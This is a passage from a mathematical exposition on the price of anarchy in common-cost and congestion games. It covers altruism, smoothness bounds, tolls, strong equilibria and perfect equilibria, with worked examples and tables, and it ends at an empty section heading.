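The simplest remedy is to use the difference between the two costs instead of their ratio. The worst equilibrium of the pair game costs 16 more than the optimum, with or without the fee. *The Calculation and Simulation of the Price of Anarchy* (2011), a study of how networks form, uses such a difference and calls it the price of anarchy, so the term can refer to either measure. Economists who design markets and cost-sharing rules had used additive measures earlier.

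Unlike a ratio, a difference depends on the unit and grows with the size of the game. A gap of 16 in dollars is 1,600 in cents, and the ten-copy game has a gap of 160 but the same ratio as a single pair. We can judge whether a gap of 16 dollars is large only by comparing it with something else, such as a budget.

Dividing one difference by another removes both the unit and the constant. For example, we can divide the saving that the players achieve by the largest possible saving, measuring both from the average cost of all profiles. In the pair game the worst equilibrium saves 92 − 20 = 72 out of a possible 92 − 4 = 88, or 82 per cent. The comparison for random quadratic costs used the same kind of ratio, with a typical equilibrium achieving about two thirds of the possible saving. However, the average of 92 is a weak baseline because it includes profiles that no sensible pair would choose,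 such as (0, 6) with a cost of 364, and these make every equilibrium look good.

A baseline can also come from the players' alternatives. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), which deals with traffic control, uses each player's reservation cost, the cost above which the player would rather withdraw. A player's surplus is the reservation cost minus the actual cost, and the measure is the surplus at the optimum divided by the surplus at the worst equilibrium. Suppose the players of the pair game would withdraw if their cost exceeded 40, which is each player's cost when neither supplies anything. The optimum gives each a surplus of 36 and the worst equilibrium a surplus of 20, so the ratio is 1.8. Adding 96 to all costs, including the reservation cost, leaves the ratio unchanged. With a reservation cost of 24, however, the ratio would be 20/4 = 5, and it grows without limit as the reservation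 cost falls towards 20. The measure therefore doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of zero, but it requires knowing the players' reservation costs.

*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) uses a Nash welfare function, which multiplies the players' surpluses instead of adding them. If one player switches from dollars to cents, the factor of 100 appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the price of anarchy and cancels. This helps when the players' costs aren't comparable. Players with a common cost and a common reservation cost all have the same surplus, so their surpluses are already comparable.

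### Ninety-two planning games

The size of the ratio in practice depends on the games studied. Amar (2026), in *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition*, calculated it exactly for 92 small trip-planning games. The calculations are part of an addendum to a 2018 doctoral thesis, and Amar wrote the addendum with the help of OpenAI's Codex. Each traveller chooses between two routes and pays a charge for every part of the route shared with others. Some also pay a penalty for taking their second route. Of the 92 games, 44 are versions of a ten-traveller example in the thesis. The other 48 have four, six or eight travellers on generated networks, such as grids and rings with shortcuts.

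With ten travellers and two routes each there are only 1,024 profiles, so Amar could check every profile and every unilateral move by computer. All 92 games have pure equilibria because charges of this kind give a potential game. Among the 88 games whose optimum has a positive total cost, the largest price of anarchy is 5, in a game with four travellers whose worst equilibrium costs 10 in total and whose optimum costs 2. In the 44 games based on the thesis, the ratio never exceeds 232/221, or about 1.05. These figures describe the networks and charges that Amar generated and do not bound the ratio for trip planning in general.

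In the remaining four games the optimum costs zero, meaning that nobody shares a road or takes a penalised route. In three of them, every equilibrium also costs zero, and Amar leaves the ratio undefined. The fourth has four travellers on a ring with shortcuts. Their costs are 3, 0, 0 and 0 in one equilibrium and all 0 in another. Two travellers would have to change routes at once to move from the first to the second. The second is better for one traveller and worse for nobody, so the first is Pareto-inefficient. Gottlob and colleagues would still count it as Pareto optimal, because they require an improvement to benefit every player.

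Amar then shows that the problem doesn't depend on dividing by exactly zero. Suppose each traveller also pays a small fixed amount ε whichever route they take. The optimum then costs 4ε and the worse equilibrium 3 + 4ε, so the ratio is

1 + 3/(4ε).

This is 1.75 for ε = 1 and 76 for ε = 0.01. Amar used Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that for any number K, some positive ε makes the equilibrium cost more than K times the optimum.

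Each traveller pays their own charges, and the social cost is the sum of these, so the largest ratio of 5 is not a result about common-cost games. The example on the ring does carry over if each of the four travellers pays the total. In the original game, only one traveller has a charge at the worse equilibrium. Whenever travellers share a road, at least two of them are charged, so this charge of 3 must be the penalty for a second route.

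If that traveller alone went back to their first route, they would overlap with others. Their overlap charges would be at least 3, because otherwise the profile would not have been an equilibrium in the original game, and the travellers they overlapped with would together be charged the same amount. The total would rise from 3 to at least 6. If another traveller moved instead, the penalty of 3 would remain, so the total could not fall. The profile is therefore still an equilibrium when each traveller's cost is the total, with a common cost of 3 against an optimum of 0. With the fixed amount ε included, the price of anarchy of this common-cost game is again 1 + 3/(4ε).

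## Bounds when costs rise with the load on shared resources

The price of anarchy of a common-cost game has no upper limit in general, but it can't exceed 3 when the shared cost is a total delay that grows in a straight line with traffic. Such costs come from congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Each player picks a set of resources from their own list of permitted sets, for instance the roads that make up one of their possible routes. When n players use a resource, each of them has a delay of an + b on it, where a and b are non-negative numbers that may differ between resources. The n users together have a delay of an² + bn, so the total is

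C = Σ (an² + bn),

with one term for each resource. Selfish players each minimise their own delay. If all players minimise C instead, they are playing a common-cost game, and one might expect them to do better.

### Politeness on the road

Suppose there are two drivers. The first can take road A or B, and the second can take road B or C. Road A always takes 3 minutes and road C always takes 5. Road B takes 2 minutes if one driver uses it and 4 minutes each if both do. The table shows the total delay.

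| | Second driver: B | Second driver: C |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver: A** | 5 | 8 |
| **First driver: B** | 8 | 7 |

If both drivers minimise the total cost, there are two equilibria, with total costs 5 and 7. In the worse one, the first driver is on B and the second on C. The second driver could arrive a minute sooner on B but stays on C because switching would delay the first driver by two minutes. A selfish driver would switch to B. The first driver would then move to A, which gives the optimum, the only equilibrium for selfish drivers.

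In other games, concern for the total cost helps. Suppose two drivers each choose between a road that takes n minutes when n drivers use it and one that always takes 2 minutes. Selfish drivers may both stay on the first road, since neither gains by switching, and their total is then 4 minutes. Drivers who minimise the total would split up and take 3 minutes.

### The worst case rises while the best case falls

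To compare the two kinds of player, give each player the cost (1 − α) times their own delay plus α times C. Selfish players have α = 0, and players with α = 1 share the cost C. The price of anarchy and the price of stability still measure the actual total delay, whatever the players minimise. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, found that altruism raises the worst ratio over all games with linear delays. In the notation of Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, it is

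(5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

The price of stability instead falls as α grows. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) shows that, in the same notation, it is exactly (1 + √3)/(α + √3).

| Weight α on the total | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 2.50 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 2.67 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 1.22 |
| 0.75 | 2.91 | 1.10 |
| 1 (common cost) | 3.00 | 1.00 |

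An argument by Chen and colleagues shows why the best equilibrium improves. For selfish players, the potential is the sum over resources of an(n + 1)/2 + bn, which is between half the total delay C and all of it. For players with weight α, the potential is (1 − α) times the selfish potential plus αC, so it lies between (1 + α)/2 times C and C itself. The profile with the lowest potential is an equilibrium, and its potential is at most the optimum's. Its total delay is therefore at most 2/(1 + α) times the lowest possible. This bound is slightly above Bilò's exact figure, except at α = 1, where both are 1.

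At α = 1 each player gives everybody's delay the same weight as their own. If players give others more weight than that, even the best equilibrium can be far worse than the optimum. Suppose two drivers each care only about the other's delay. Each can take a shared road, which takes n minutes when n drivers use it, or their own private road, which takes 1,000 minutes. If both are on the shared road, either will leave to spare the other a minute. The best equilibrium therefore has one driver on the shared road and the other on a private road, for a total delay of 1,001 minutes, compared with 4 if both shared. Bilò proves that even the price of stability is unbounded when players care only about others' delay.

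The price of anarchy can be higher when players' concern for others is uneven than when all players are selfish or all minimise the total cost. If some players are selfish and others minimise the total, Bilò's upper bound is 4, lower than the 7 from the formula of Chen and colleagues. If each player may care about some of the others and not the rest, but never more than about themselves, the price of anarchy is exactly 17/3.

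A mixed group of selfish and altruistic players may not even have an equilibrium. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2009) gives an example with three selfish drivers, one altruist and two identical roads. The delay on a road is 4, 8, 9 or 11 for one, two, three or four drivers. When there are two drivers on each road, the altruist switches roads because this lowers the total delay from 32 to 31. A selfish driver on the road with three then switches to the other, lowering their own delay from 9 to 8, and there are two on each road again. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that an equilibrium always exists with linear delays, since there is then a potential for any mixture.

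### Why the total is at most three times the optimum

Suppose all players minimise C. Let x be the number of users of a resource at an equilibrium and o the number at an optimum. Suppose only one player switches from their equilibrium set to their set at the optimum. On each resource the player joins, the number of users rises from x to x + 1 and C rises by a(2x + 1) + b. On each resource the player leaves, C falls by a(2x − 1) + b. At an equilibrium the total increase must be at least as large as the total reduction. This inequality still holds if we count a resource in both sets as joined and then left, because doing so adds 2a to the net increase.

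Each player gives one such inequality. In the sum of them all, players join each resource o times and leave it x times, so

Σ [a(2ox + o − 2x² + x) + b(o − x)] ≥ 0.

The rest of the proof depends on a fact about whole numbers. For all whole numbers x and o from 0 upwards,

x² − 2ox − x − o + 3o² ≥ 0.

For o = 0 the left side is x(x − 1), and for o = 1 it is (x − 1)(x − 2). Neither product can be negative, since no whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 2. For larger o, the left side is lowest at x = o + ½, where it equals 2o² − 2o − ¼, which is positive. It follows that 2ox + o − 2x² + x is at most 3o² − x². Putting this into the sum gives

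Σ (ax² + bx) ≤ Σ (3ao² + bo).

The left side is the equilibrium's cost, and the right side is at most three times the optimum's.

This is an instance of the smoothness method, Tim Roughgarden's general method for proving such bounds. In its original form, for selfish players, a game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two profiles x and o, the sum of the costs that the players would have if each alone switched from x to their part of o is at most λC(o) + μC(x). At an equilibrium x, this sum is at least C(x) because nobody gains by switching, so C(x) is at most λ/(1 − μ) times C(o) if μ is below 1. With linear delays, the inequality (x + 1)o ≤ (5o² + x²)/3, which holds for whole numbers x and o, gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and hence the bound of 5/2.

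Chen and colleagues adapted the definition to altruistic players. For players who minimise the total, the sum to bound is C(x) plus the changes in C that the separate switches cause. The proof above shows that this sum is at most 3C(o), so λ = 3 and μ = 0.

Smoothness must hold for every pair of profiles, including those where x is not an equilibrium. We can therefore average the inequality over random profiles, so the bound of 3 also covers equilibria in which players randomise or follow a mediator. It also covers repeated play that never settles into an equilibrium. If each player's average cost over many rounds approaches that of the best single strategy they could have used throughout, then in the long run the average total delay is at most three times the optimum.

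### Three players who reach the bound

Chen and colleagues show that the ratio can't be lowered for any α. Their game for α = 1 has three players and six resources. With n users, h₁, h₂ and h₃ each have a delay of 2n, and g₁, g₂ and g₃ each have a delay of n. Player i uses either the pair h_i and g_i, or the three resources g_(i+1), h_(i−1) and h_(i+1). The indices are cyclic, so 1 comes after 3.

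If everyone picks their pair, each resource has one user, and the total is 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 9. If everyone picks their triple, each h has two users and each g has one, so the total is 3 × 8 + 3 × 1 = 27.

The second profile is only just an equilibrium, because player 1 can switch to the pair without changing the total delay of 27. The switch raises the number of users of h₁ from two to three, which adds 10, and the number on g₁ from one to two, which adds 3. Leaving h₂ and h₃ saves 6 each and leaving g₂ saves 1, so the savings also come to 13. Player 1's delay would fall from 9 to 8, while the other two players' delays would rise by 1 in total. If the players were selfish, player 1 would therefore switch, the others would follow, and the optimum would be the only equilibrium.

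Replacing the delay 2n on the h resources with wn shows how concern for others keeps the bad profile an equilibrium. The ratio between the two profiles is then (4w + 1)/(w + 1), which grows with w, but a larger w also makes the triple less attractive. Selfish players keep the triple as long as w is at most 1, and the ratio at w = 1 is 5/2. Players with weight α keep it up to w = 1 + α, because they also count the extra delay that a player who leaves would impose on the two players already on the new resource. At α = 1 this allows w = 2 and a ratio of 3.

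The tie in this example follows from a general result. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that whenever a game reaches the worst ratio for its class, every player is indifferent between their strategy at the bad equilibrium and their strategy at the optimum. In the three-player game, if one player switches to the pair despite gaining nothing, the second player's switch lowers the total to 21 and the third's lowers it to 9.

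Hill and colleagues use a stability margin to measure how strongly players prefer to stay at an equilibrium, and bound the price of anarchy for a given margin with a linear program. The margin is the sum of the players' cost increases from switching alone to their strategies in the optimum, divided by the equilibrium's total cost. When each player minimises the total cost C, the proof above gives a bound directly. If the margin is S, the changes in C add up to S times C(x), and they are at most 3C(o) − C(x), so the equilibrium costs at most 3/(1 + S) times the optimum. This bound falls as S grows, and is 2 when S = ½.

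### When everyone may use any single resource

Chen and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium is optimal if the players are altruistic, meaning that each minimises the total delay, and each uses exactly one resource and may choose any. The delays need not be linear, as long as the total delay on a resource with n users, n times the delay per user, is a convex function of n.

In such a game, C depends only on how many players use each resource. At an equilibrium, moving one player to another resource doesn't lower C, so adding a player to any resource raises C by at least as much as removing a player from any other resource lowers it. Any other distribution can be reached by moving players one at a time from resources that have too many to resources that have too few. Because each resource's total delay is convex in its number of players, later removals from the same resource lower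 C by no more than the first, and later additions raise it by no less, so no step lowers C. The argument resembles the one for drivers with identical routes and an M-convex potential, with total delay in place of the potential.

Caragiannis and colleagues showed that, for linear delays and weight α, the worst ratio in these games is 4/(3 + α), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. The example of the two drivers who should split up reaches this ratio for every α if the road with the constant delay takes 2 + α minutes instead of 2.

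The result does not extend to mixed equilibria. Suppose m players each pick one of m identical roads at random, and a road with n players has delay n. No player can do better than choosing at random while the others do the same, so this is an equilibrium. The expected total delay is 2m − 1, while the optimum is m, so the ratio approaches 2 as m grows, at every level of altruism. A smoothness bound would also apply to these mixed equilibria, so it can't prove that the pure ones are optimal.

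Both of the other conditions also matter. The drivers on roads A, B and C each use a single road, but because their lists differ, they can get stuck at 7 instead of 5. According to Bilò, the bounds of Caragiannis and colleagues, including the limit of 3, are already exact for games of this kind. Even with a common list, an equilibrium can be worse than the best arrangement if delays level off. Suppose six drivers share two roads, each with no delay for a driver alone but a delay of 5 minutes each for two or more. Three on each road is an equilibrium with a total of 30, because moving one driver leaves everybody with a delay of 5. If one driver had a road alone, the total would be 25.

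Hoefer and Skopalik ask how many selfish players must become altruists for every equilibrium to be optimal. In games where players have different lists of strategies or where delays level off, suboptimal equilibria can remain even when all players are altruists.

### Steeper delays and tolls

A road authority can make selfish drivers behave as if they minimised the total by charging each of them for the delay they cause to others. On a road where n drivers each have a delay of ℓ(n), this marginal-cost toll is

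(n − 1)(ℓ(n) − ℓ(n − 1)).

A driver's delay and toll together equal the amount by which the driver raises the total C, which counts delays but not tolls. Changing route therefore changes the driver's delay plus toll by exactly as much as it changes C, so the equilibria are those of the common-cost game. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, computed the worst ratios for delays that are polynomials with non-negative coefficients. A local toll depends only on the road's own delay function.

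| Highest power of n in the delay | No toll | Marginal-cost toll (common cost) | Best local toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.10 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.55 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 55.45 |
| 6 | 12,345 | 21,337 | 968 |

In every row, the marginal-cost toll has a worse guarantee than no toll, although it makes the optimum an equilibrium. The best local toll has a much better worst-case guarantee, even when it can't vary with traffic. For quadratic delays, a fixed charge of three times the coefficient of n² limits the ratio to 16/3. So a designer who wants to limit the cost of the worst equilibrium should not simply give every player the total cost as their objective. Paccagnan and colleagues leave open how tolls designed against the worst case affect less pessimistic measures.

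They also give an example with two drivers and linear delays in which the total delay is 2 without tolls and 6 with marginal-cost tolls. These figures arise, for instance, if a road with n drivers has delay n and each driver can take either a direct road or a detour over two empty roads and then the other driver's direct road. Without tolls, both drivers take their direct roads. With tolls, it is also an equilibrium for both to take their detours, where each uses three roads alone. A driver who switched to the direct road would reduce their own delay from 3 to 2 but delay the other by 1, and the toll of 1 would cancel the gain.

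When traffic is a continuous flow and each driver has a negligible effect on the loads, marginal-cost tolls make every equilibrium optimal. The loads are real numbers and C is convex and differentiable in them, so the adding-up proof for convex costs applies. The same tolls become optimal as the number of drivers grows on a fixed network, but the worst-case ratio is still 3 because the worst case can use a different network for each number of drivers.

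Even when traffic is continuous, a mix of altruism and selfishness can make congestion worse than if everyone were selfish. Brown (2020) shows this in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* for networks built by joining roads in series and in parallel. The possible harm is greatest when half of the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1.

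Users who each control a large flow and can split it between routes fall between these models. *From Altruism to Non-Cooperation in Routing Games* (Azad, Altman and El-Azouzi, 2008) gives numerical examples with up to three equilibria at some degrees of cooperation, including on a network of parallel links where selfish users have only one. If all users weighted every user's cost equally, they would share one cost function. With the linear link costs in these examples, that function is convex and differentiable, so all equilibria would have the same cost.

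### Costs outside the bound

The bound depends on costs that rise with use. In a fair cost-sharing game, each resource has a fixed price that its users split equally, so it becomes cheaper for each user as others join. The total cost is the sum of the prices of all resources in use. Suppose n players, at least two, all use a facility with price K when another with price 1 would serve them as well. Selfish players each pay K/n and stay only if this is at most 1, so the price of anarchy is n. Players who minimise the total never leave alone, however large K is, because the others would still owe K and the move would add 1, so their price of anarchy is unbounded.

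For weights between these extremes, Chen and colleagues prove that the worst ratio is n/(1 − α). The price of stability is at most (1 − α)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) + α, and this bound again falls to 1 as α rises to 1.

Chen and colleagues also study utility games, where players add items to a common pool and each item is worth less the more the pool already contains. In these games, the best outcome can be worth twice as much as an equilibrium, but never more, whatever the level of altruism. For example, suppose that welfare is the number of different items in the pool, that player 1 supplies item 1 or item 2, and that player 2 supplies item 1 or nothing. If player 1 supplies item 1 and player 2 supplies nothing, welfare is 1 and neither player can raise it alone, but it would be 2 if player 1 supplied item 2 and player 2 supplied item 1.

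The bound can also fail for linear delays if b is negative. Piliouras and colleagues show that the price of anarchy for selfish players is then unbounded, even with two players, two strategies each and four resources whose delays are positive for every possible number of users. It is also unbounded when players minimise the total. In the network with two direct roads, if the delay on those roads is n − 0.99, so that a driver alone takes 0.01 minutes, and each detour is a single road that takes 2 minutes, the total is 0.02 when both drivers go direct and 4.02 when both take their detours. If only one driver switched back, the total would still be 4.02, so the detours are an equilibrium that costs 201 times the optimum. The proof fails at its last step because 3ao² + bo is no longer at most 3(ao² + bo). A road with no delay for one driver and a delay that grows linearly with each additional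 driver, much as in Amar's planning games, has b = −a.

In all of these games, users of a resource count equally. Li and Ma (2026), in *The Fixed-Server Locality Gap of Count–Load Assignment Games*, study jobs of different sizes. Each job runs on one of the servers open to it or, in some cases, locally at a fixed cost. A server's cost is proportional to the number of its jobs times their combined size, and each job may also add a fixed cost for using a server. Each player's cost is their effect on the total cost, so the equilibria are again those of a common-cost game.

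If all jobs have the same size, a server's cost is proportional to n² and the limit of 3 applies. With unequal sizes the ratio can be much larger. Suppose ten jobs of size 1 run on the only server at a total cost of 10 × 10 = 100, and a job of size 100 runs locally at a cost of 1,110. The large job would raise the server's cost by 1,110, to 11 × 110 = 1,210, so its owner gains nothing by joining. If each small job can run locally at a cost of 19, its owner gains nothing by leaving, since one departure lowers the server's cost by 100 − 81 = 19. This equilibrium costs 100 + 1,110 = 1,210. With the large job on the server and the small ones run locally, the total would be 100 + 190 = 290, so the ratio is about 4.2.

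Li and Ma prove how fast the worst ratio grows with κ, the largest allowed ratio between two job sizes. With at most M servers it grows in proportion to

κ^(1 − 1/2^M),

so the exponent is 1/2 for one server, 3/4 for two and 7/8 for three. The upper bound holds for any number of jobs and any lists of permitted servers, and a matching family of games shows that no smaller exponent is possible. For one server, the bound is 4√κ, or 40 in the example, where the actual ratio is about 4.2. The constants in the general bound depend on M, and the exponents describe specially built games. Li and Ma also enumerated 2,800 synthetic games exactly and found inefficient equilibria among them, but they point out that their theorem gives no estimate of how often equilibria as bad as the worst case occur.

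## Equilibria that survive group moves or small mistakes

The bounds so far cover every pure equilibrium, including those that two players could improve on by moving together and those that last only if nobody makes a mistake. Excluding these leaves fewer equilibria and, in some games, only good ones.

### Moves by groups of players

A profile is a k-strong equilibrium if no group of at most k players can lower the cost by changing their strategies together while everybody else keeps theirs. For k = 1 this is an ordinary equilibrium. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1959 for groups of any size. His players may have different interests, and a group changes strategies only if every member gains.

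A finite common-cost game has a k-strong equilibrium for every k, because no group of players can improve on an optimum. The set of k-strong equilibria can only shrink as k grows, since a profile that withstands groups of up to k + 1 players also withstands groups of up to k. At k = n only the optima remain, because all the players together can reach any profile.

Games without a common cost may have no such equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has no 2-strong profile, because both suspects gain if they leave its only equilibrium together. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) therefore looks for a correlated strategy that minimises the average gain from group moves. Such a strategy always exists, but the paper proves that finding one is NP-hard.

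In the ten-copy game, only one of the 9,765,625 equilibria, the optimum, survives if any two players can move together. At every other equilibrium, at least one pair is not at (3, 3), and its two members can lower the cost by moving there together. Groups of two are enough, even with twenty players, because the cost splits into a separate term for each pair.

Letting pairs switch together also helps in the three-player example that reaches the limit of 3 for linear delays. Two players can lower the total delay of the bad profile from 27 to 21 this way, so it is not 2-strong. The optimum is the only 2-strong profile, so the price of anarchy of this game falls from 3 to 1.

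Other games need much larger groups. Suppose 20 hikers have a common cost of 1 if all of them meet at the hut, B if all meet at the bridge, and B + 7 otherwise. If all are at the bridge, no group of up to 19 hikers can gain by moving together, so the price of anarchy is at least B until all 20 can move together. *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (2025) finds a similar threshold in games without a common cost. With T time steps, where T is more than 2, the price of anarchy is infinite if groups have at most T − 2 members. If prices rise over time, allowing groups of T − 1 to move together lowers it to at most T.

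### A bound for groups

Ferguson and colleagues extend the smoothness method to groups. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, state it in costs. Take any two profiles x and o, and let a random group of k players switch from x to their part of o. The method needs numbers λ and μ, neither of them negative, such that always

average cost after the switch ≤ λC(o) − μC(x).

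Now let x be a k-strong equilibrium and o an optimum. No group of k can lower the cost, so C(x) is at most the cost after any such switch, and therefore at most the average. This gives C(x) ≤ λC(o) − μC(x), or

C(x) ≤ λ/(1 + μ) · C(o).

A k-strong equilibrium is also stable against joint deviations by groups of fewer than k players, so the argument works for every group size up to k. The largest size often gives the best bound, but not always.

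Most of this work uses a welfare W to be maximised, which reverses the inequalities. Every k-strong equilibrium then achieves at least a fraction λ/(1 + μ) of the best welfare, where the fraction is between 0 and 1. Its reciprocal is at least 1, like a price of anarchy, but it bounds a ratio of welfares rather than costs. For example, if an equilibrium covers one of two items and the optimum covers both, the ratio of welfares is 2. If the players instead minimise the number of uncovered items, the costs are 1 and 0, and the ratio is infinite.

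### Exact values from linear programs

When the welfare is a sum over resources, Ferguson and colleagues calculate the exact worst ratio with a linear program. Each resource matters only through three counts: how many players use it only at the equilibrium, only at the optimum, and in both. With 20 players, there are 1,770 combinations of these counts. The program has one unknown for each combination, the total value of the resources with those counts. Averaging the conditions for a k-strong equilibrium over all groups of each size gives k linear inequalities. The program fixes the equilibrium's welfare at 1 and maximises the optimum's. Every solution corresponds to an actual game, so the bound is exact.

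In a covering problem, each player picks a set of items from their own list of permitted sets, and the welfare is the total value of the items that somebody picks. Here we can solve the program by hand. In the worst case, every covered item has one holder at the equilibrium and a different one at the optimum. A random group of k switching players loses such an item if it includes the present holder but not the future one, which has probability k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)). The group gains an uncovered item that one player would hold at the optimum with probability k/n. The switch doesn't raise the average welfare as long as the uncovered items are worth at most (n − k)/(n − 1) times the covered ones. The optimum is therefore worth at most

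1 + (n − k)/(n − 1)

times the equilibrium. The ratio is 2 when players act alone and 1 when all act together.

A similar calculation works for linear delays when all players minimise the total. Let a resource have u users at the equilibrium and v at the optimum, and write q for (n − k)/(n − 1). After a random group of k has switched, the average of the squared number of users is at most

u² + (k/n) · [v² − u² + q(u + v − (v − u)²)].

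Combining this with the fact about whole numbers that proved the limit of 3 gives

C(x) ≤ (1 + 2q) · C(o).

The limit thus falls linearly from 3 at k = 1 to 1 at k = n. For three players and groups of two it is 2, and a variant of the three-player example reaches it. In this variant, the delay on the h resources is n/2 instead of 2n, and the bad profile costs 9. The cost is 10.5 if one player switches, 9 if two switch and 4.5 if all three switch, so the bad profile is 2-strong and costs twice the optimum.

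Ferguson and colleagues ask how much altruistic players must collaborate before their guarantee is better than the 2.5 for selfish players acting alone. By their formula, a group must contain about a quarter of the players, or six out of 20.

### What larger groups cost

For 20 players with two choices each, the table lists the worst ratios alongside the number of other profiles whose cost a k-strong equilibrium must not exceed. The last column gives the average number of k-strong equilibria when costs are in random order. This average is the total number of profiles divided by the size of the set in which an equilibrium must have the lowest cost.

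| Largest group | Profiles to compare | Worst ratio, linear delays | Worst ratio, covering | Equilibria, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 49,932 |
| 2 | 210 | 2.89 | 1.95 | 4,970 |
| 5 | 21,699 | 2.58 | 1.79 | 48 |
| 10 | 616,665 | 2.05 | 1.53 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

Letting pairs of players move together multiplies the number of comparisons by about ten and barely changes the worst-case guarantees. When the order is random, however, pair moves remove nine tenths of the equilibria. If the costs are uniform between 0 and 1, the average cost of an equilibrium also falls, from 0.045 to 0.0047.

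A designer may gain more by changing the players' objective than by letting them collaborate. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) report in *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* that, in a covering problem with 20 players acting alone, the best objective guarantees about 63.2 per cent of the optimal welfare, compared with 50 per cent when players maximise the welfare itself. Players who maximise the welfare need to act in groups of nine to match the higher guarantee.

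Players can find a k-strong equilibrium by letting every group of k take turns choosing its best joint response. Ferguson and colleagues prove that with m strategies per player this takes at most on the order of

mⁿ · (m/(m − 1))ᵏ

evaluations of the welfare. For groups of five, the second factor is 32 if players have two strategies and only 1.7 if they have ten. But the guarantee is weak for any k, since evaluating all mⁿ profiles once would find the optimum.

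They also show that if random groups of k players keep updating, the long-run average of the expected welfare is at least λ/(2(1 + μ)) times the optimum, even if the players haven't yet reached an equilibrium.

Ferguson and colleagues ran a simulation 100 times in which 25 players each had up to ten strategies, each a set drawn from 100 resources. Random groups of a fixed size, from one to five players, took turns updating their strategies. Larger groups reached higher welfare for the same number of updates. Measured by the number of evaluations, smaller groups reached moderate welfare sooner, but larger groups reached high welfare much more regularly.

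### Small mistakes

Some bad equilibria disappear without any group moves if players occasionally make mistakes. In Nash's two-by-two example, each player's cost is 0 if both pick their first strategy and 1 otherwise, so the equilibrium in which both pick their second makes the price of anarchy infinite. If the second player intends to pick the second strategy but picks the first by mistake with a small probability ε, the first player does better with the first strategy, which has an expected cost of 1 − ε, than with the second, which has a cost of 1. Only the equilibrium in which both pick their first strategy is left, so the price of anarchy is 1.

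Reinhard Selten turned this idea into a definition in 1975. Suppose players use every strategy with some positive probability, but use any strategy that isn't a best response with probability at most ε. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of such behaviour as ε goes to zero. An equilibrium has to survive only one pattern of mistakes to be perfect, so some bad equilibria still qualify. The following costs are modelled on an example by Roger Myerson that Anagnostides and colleagues discuss.

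| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| **Second** | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **Third** | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The third strategy is always worse than the second, so a sensible player would choose it only by mistake. If the other player means to pick the second but picks each of the others with probability ε, the first strategy costs 1 + 8ε and the second 1 + 7ε, so both choosing the second is a perfect equilibrium. Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, also requires a costlier mistake to be rarer than a less costly one by at least a factor of ε. Picking the third strategy by mistake is much costlier than picking the first, so it must be much rarer. The first strategy then costs less than the second, so only the optimum is proper.

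Even an optimum can fail Selten's test. If two players each have a cost of 1 when both pick their second strategy and 0 otherwise, three of the four profiles are optimal, but only the one in which both pick their first strategy is perfect. In the other two optima, one player picks the second strategy, so a mistake by the other would raise both players' costs to 1.

### Strict equilibria survive

Small mistakes can rule out an equilibrium only if some player is indifferent between staying and switching. If every player would lose by switching, sufficiently rare mistakes by others can't outweigh that loss. Every strict equilibrium, including all five in the pair game, is therefore perfect and proper.

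At (1, 1), a player who moves to 2 alone raises the cost by 3. If the other player makes a mistake with probability ε and is then equally likely to choose any of the other six numbers, the expected increase becomes 3 − 42ε, so staying at 1 is best as long as ε is below 1/14. Above that rate, (1, 1) and (5, 5) are no longer equilibria, but (2, 2) and (4, 4) remain equilibria until ε reaches 1/3. Perfect equilibrium depends only on the limit as mistakes become rare, so the price of anarchy of the pair game is still 5.

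The bad profile in the original three-player example isn't strict, because one player's switch leaves the total unchanged. It isn't perfect either, because once one player has switched by mistake, a second player's switch lowers the total. But if the delay on the h resources is 1.9n instead of 2n, the bad profile becomes strict and still costs 2.97 times the optimum. Requiring perfection therefore doesn't lower the limit of 3 for linear delays.

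Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, for selfish players whose delays are polynomials of degree d, the price of anarchy of pure perfect or proper equilibria is still at least d raised to a power that grows in proportion to d.

### Finding equilibria that withstand mistakes

Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a pure perfect or proper equilibrium is PLS-complete in potential games with a short description, as is finding an ordinary pure equilibrium. Their method runs best-response descent and treats ε as a symbol, so each cost is a polynomial in ε. Players compare costs by their constant terms first, then by their coefficients of ε, and so on.

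Checking whether a given profile is a perfect equilibrium can be harder than finding one. Deciding whether a particular pure profile is perfect is NP-hard, even with three players, a common cost and the full cost table. One can find a perfect equilibrium in the same game by including the mistakes in the costs and picking the profile with the lowest cost.

Allowing for mistakes can also make descent exponentially longer. In one construction by Anagnostides and colleagues, the players divide the nodes of a network between two sides, and three players vote on each node. Once all three agree, no single vote changes the outcome, so ordinary descent soon stops. If the others may make mistakes, any vote might change the outcome, and the players may have to make a very long series of improvements.

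Another construction has the opposite effect. Two extra players can earn a large reward for everybody by acting together. Without mistakes, neither gains by acting alone, and descent can take exponentially many steps. If each allows for a mistake by the other, both act and descent is short.

### Choosing the equilibrium that is best for everyone

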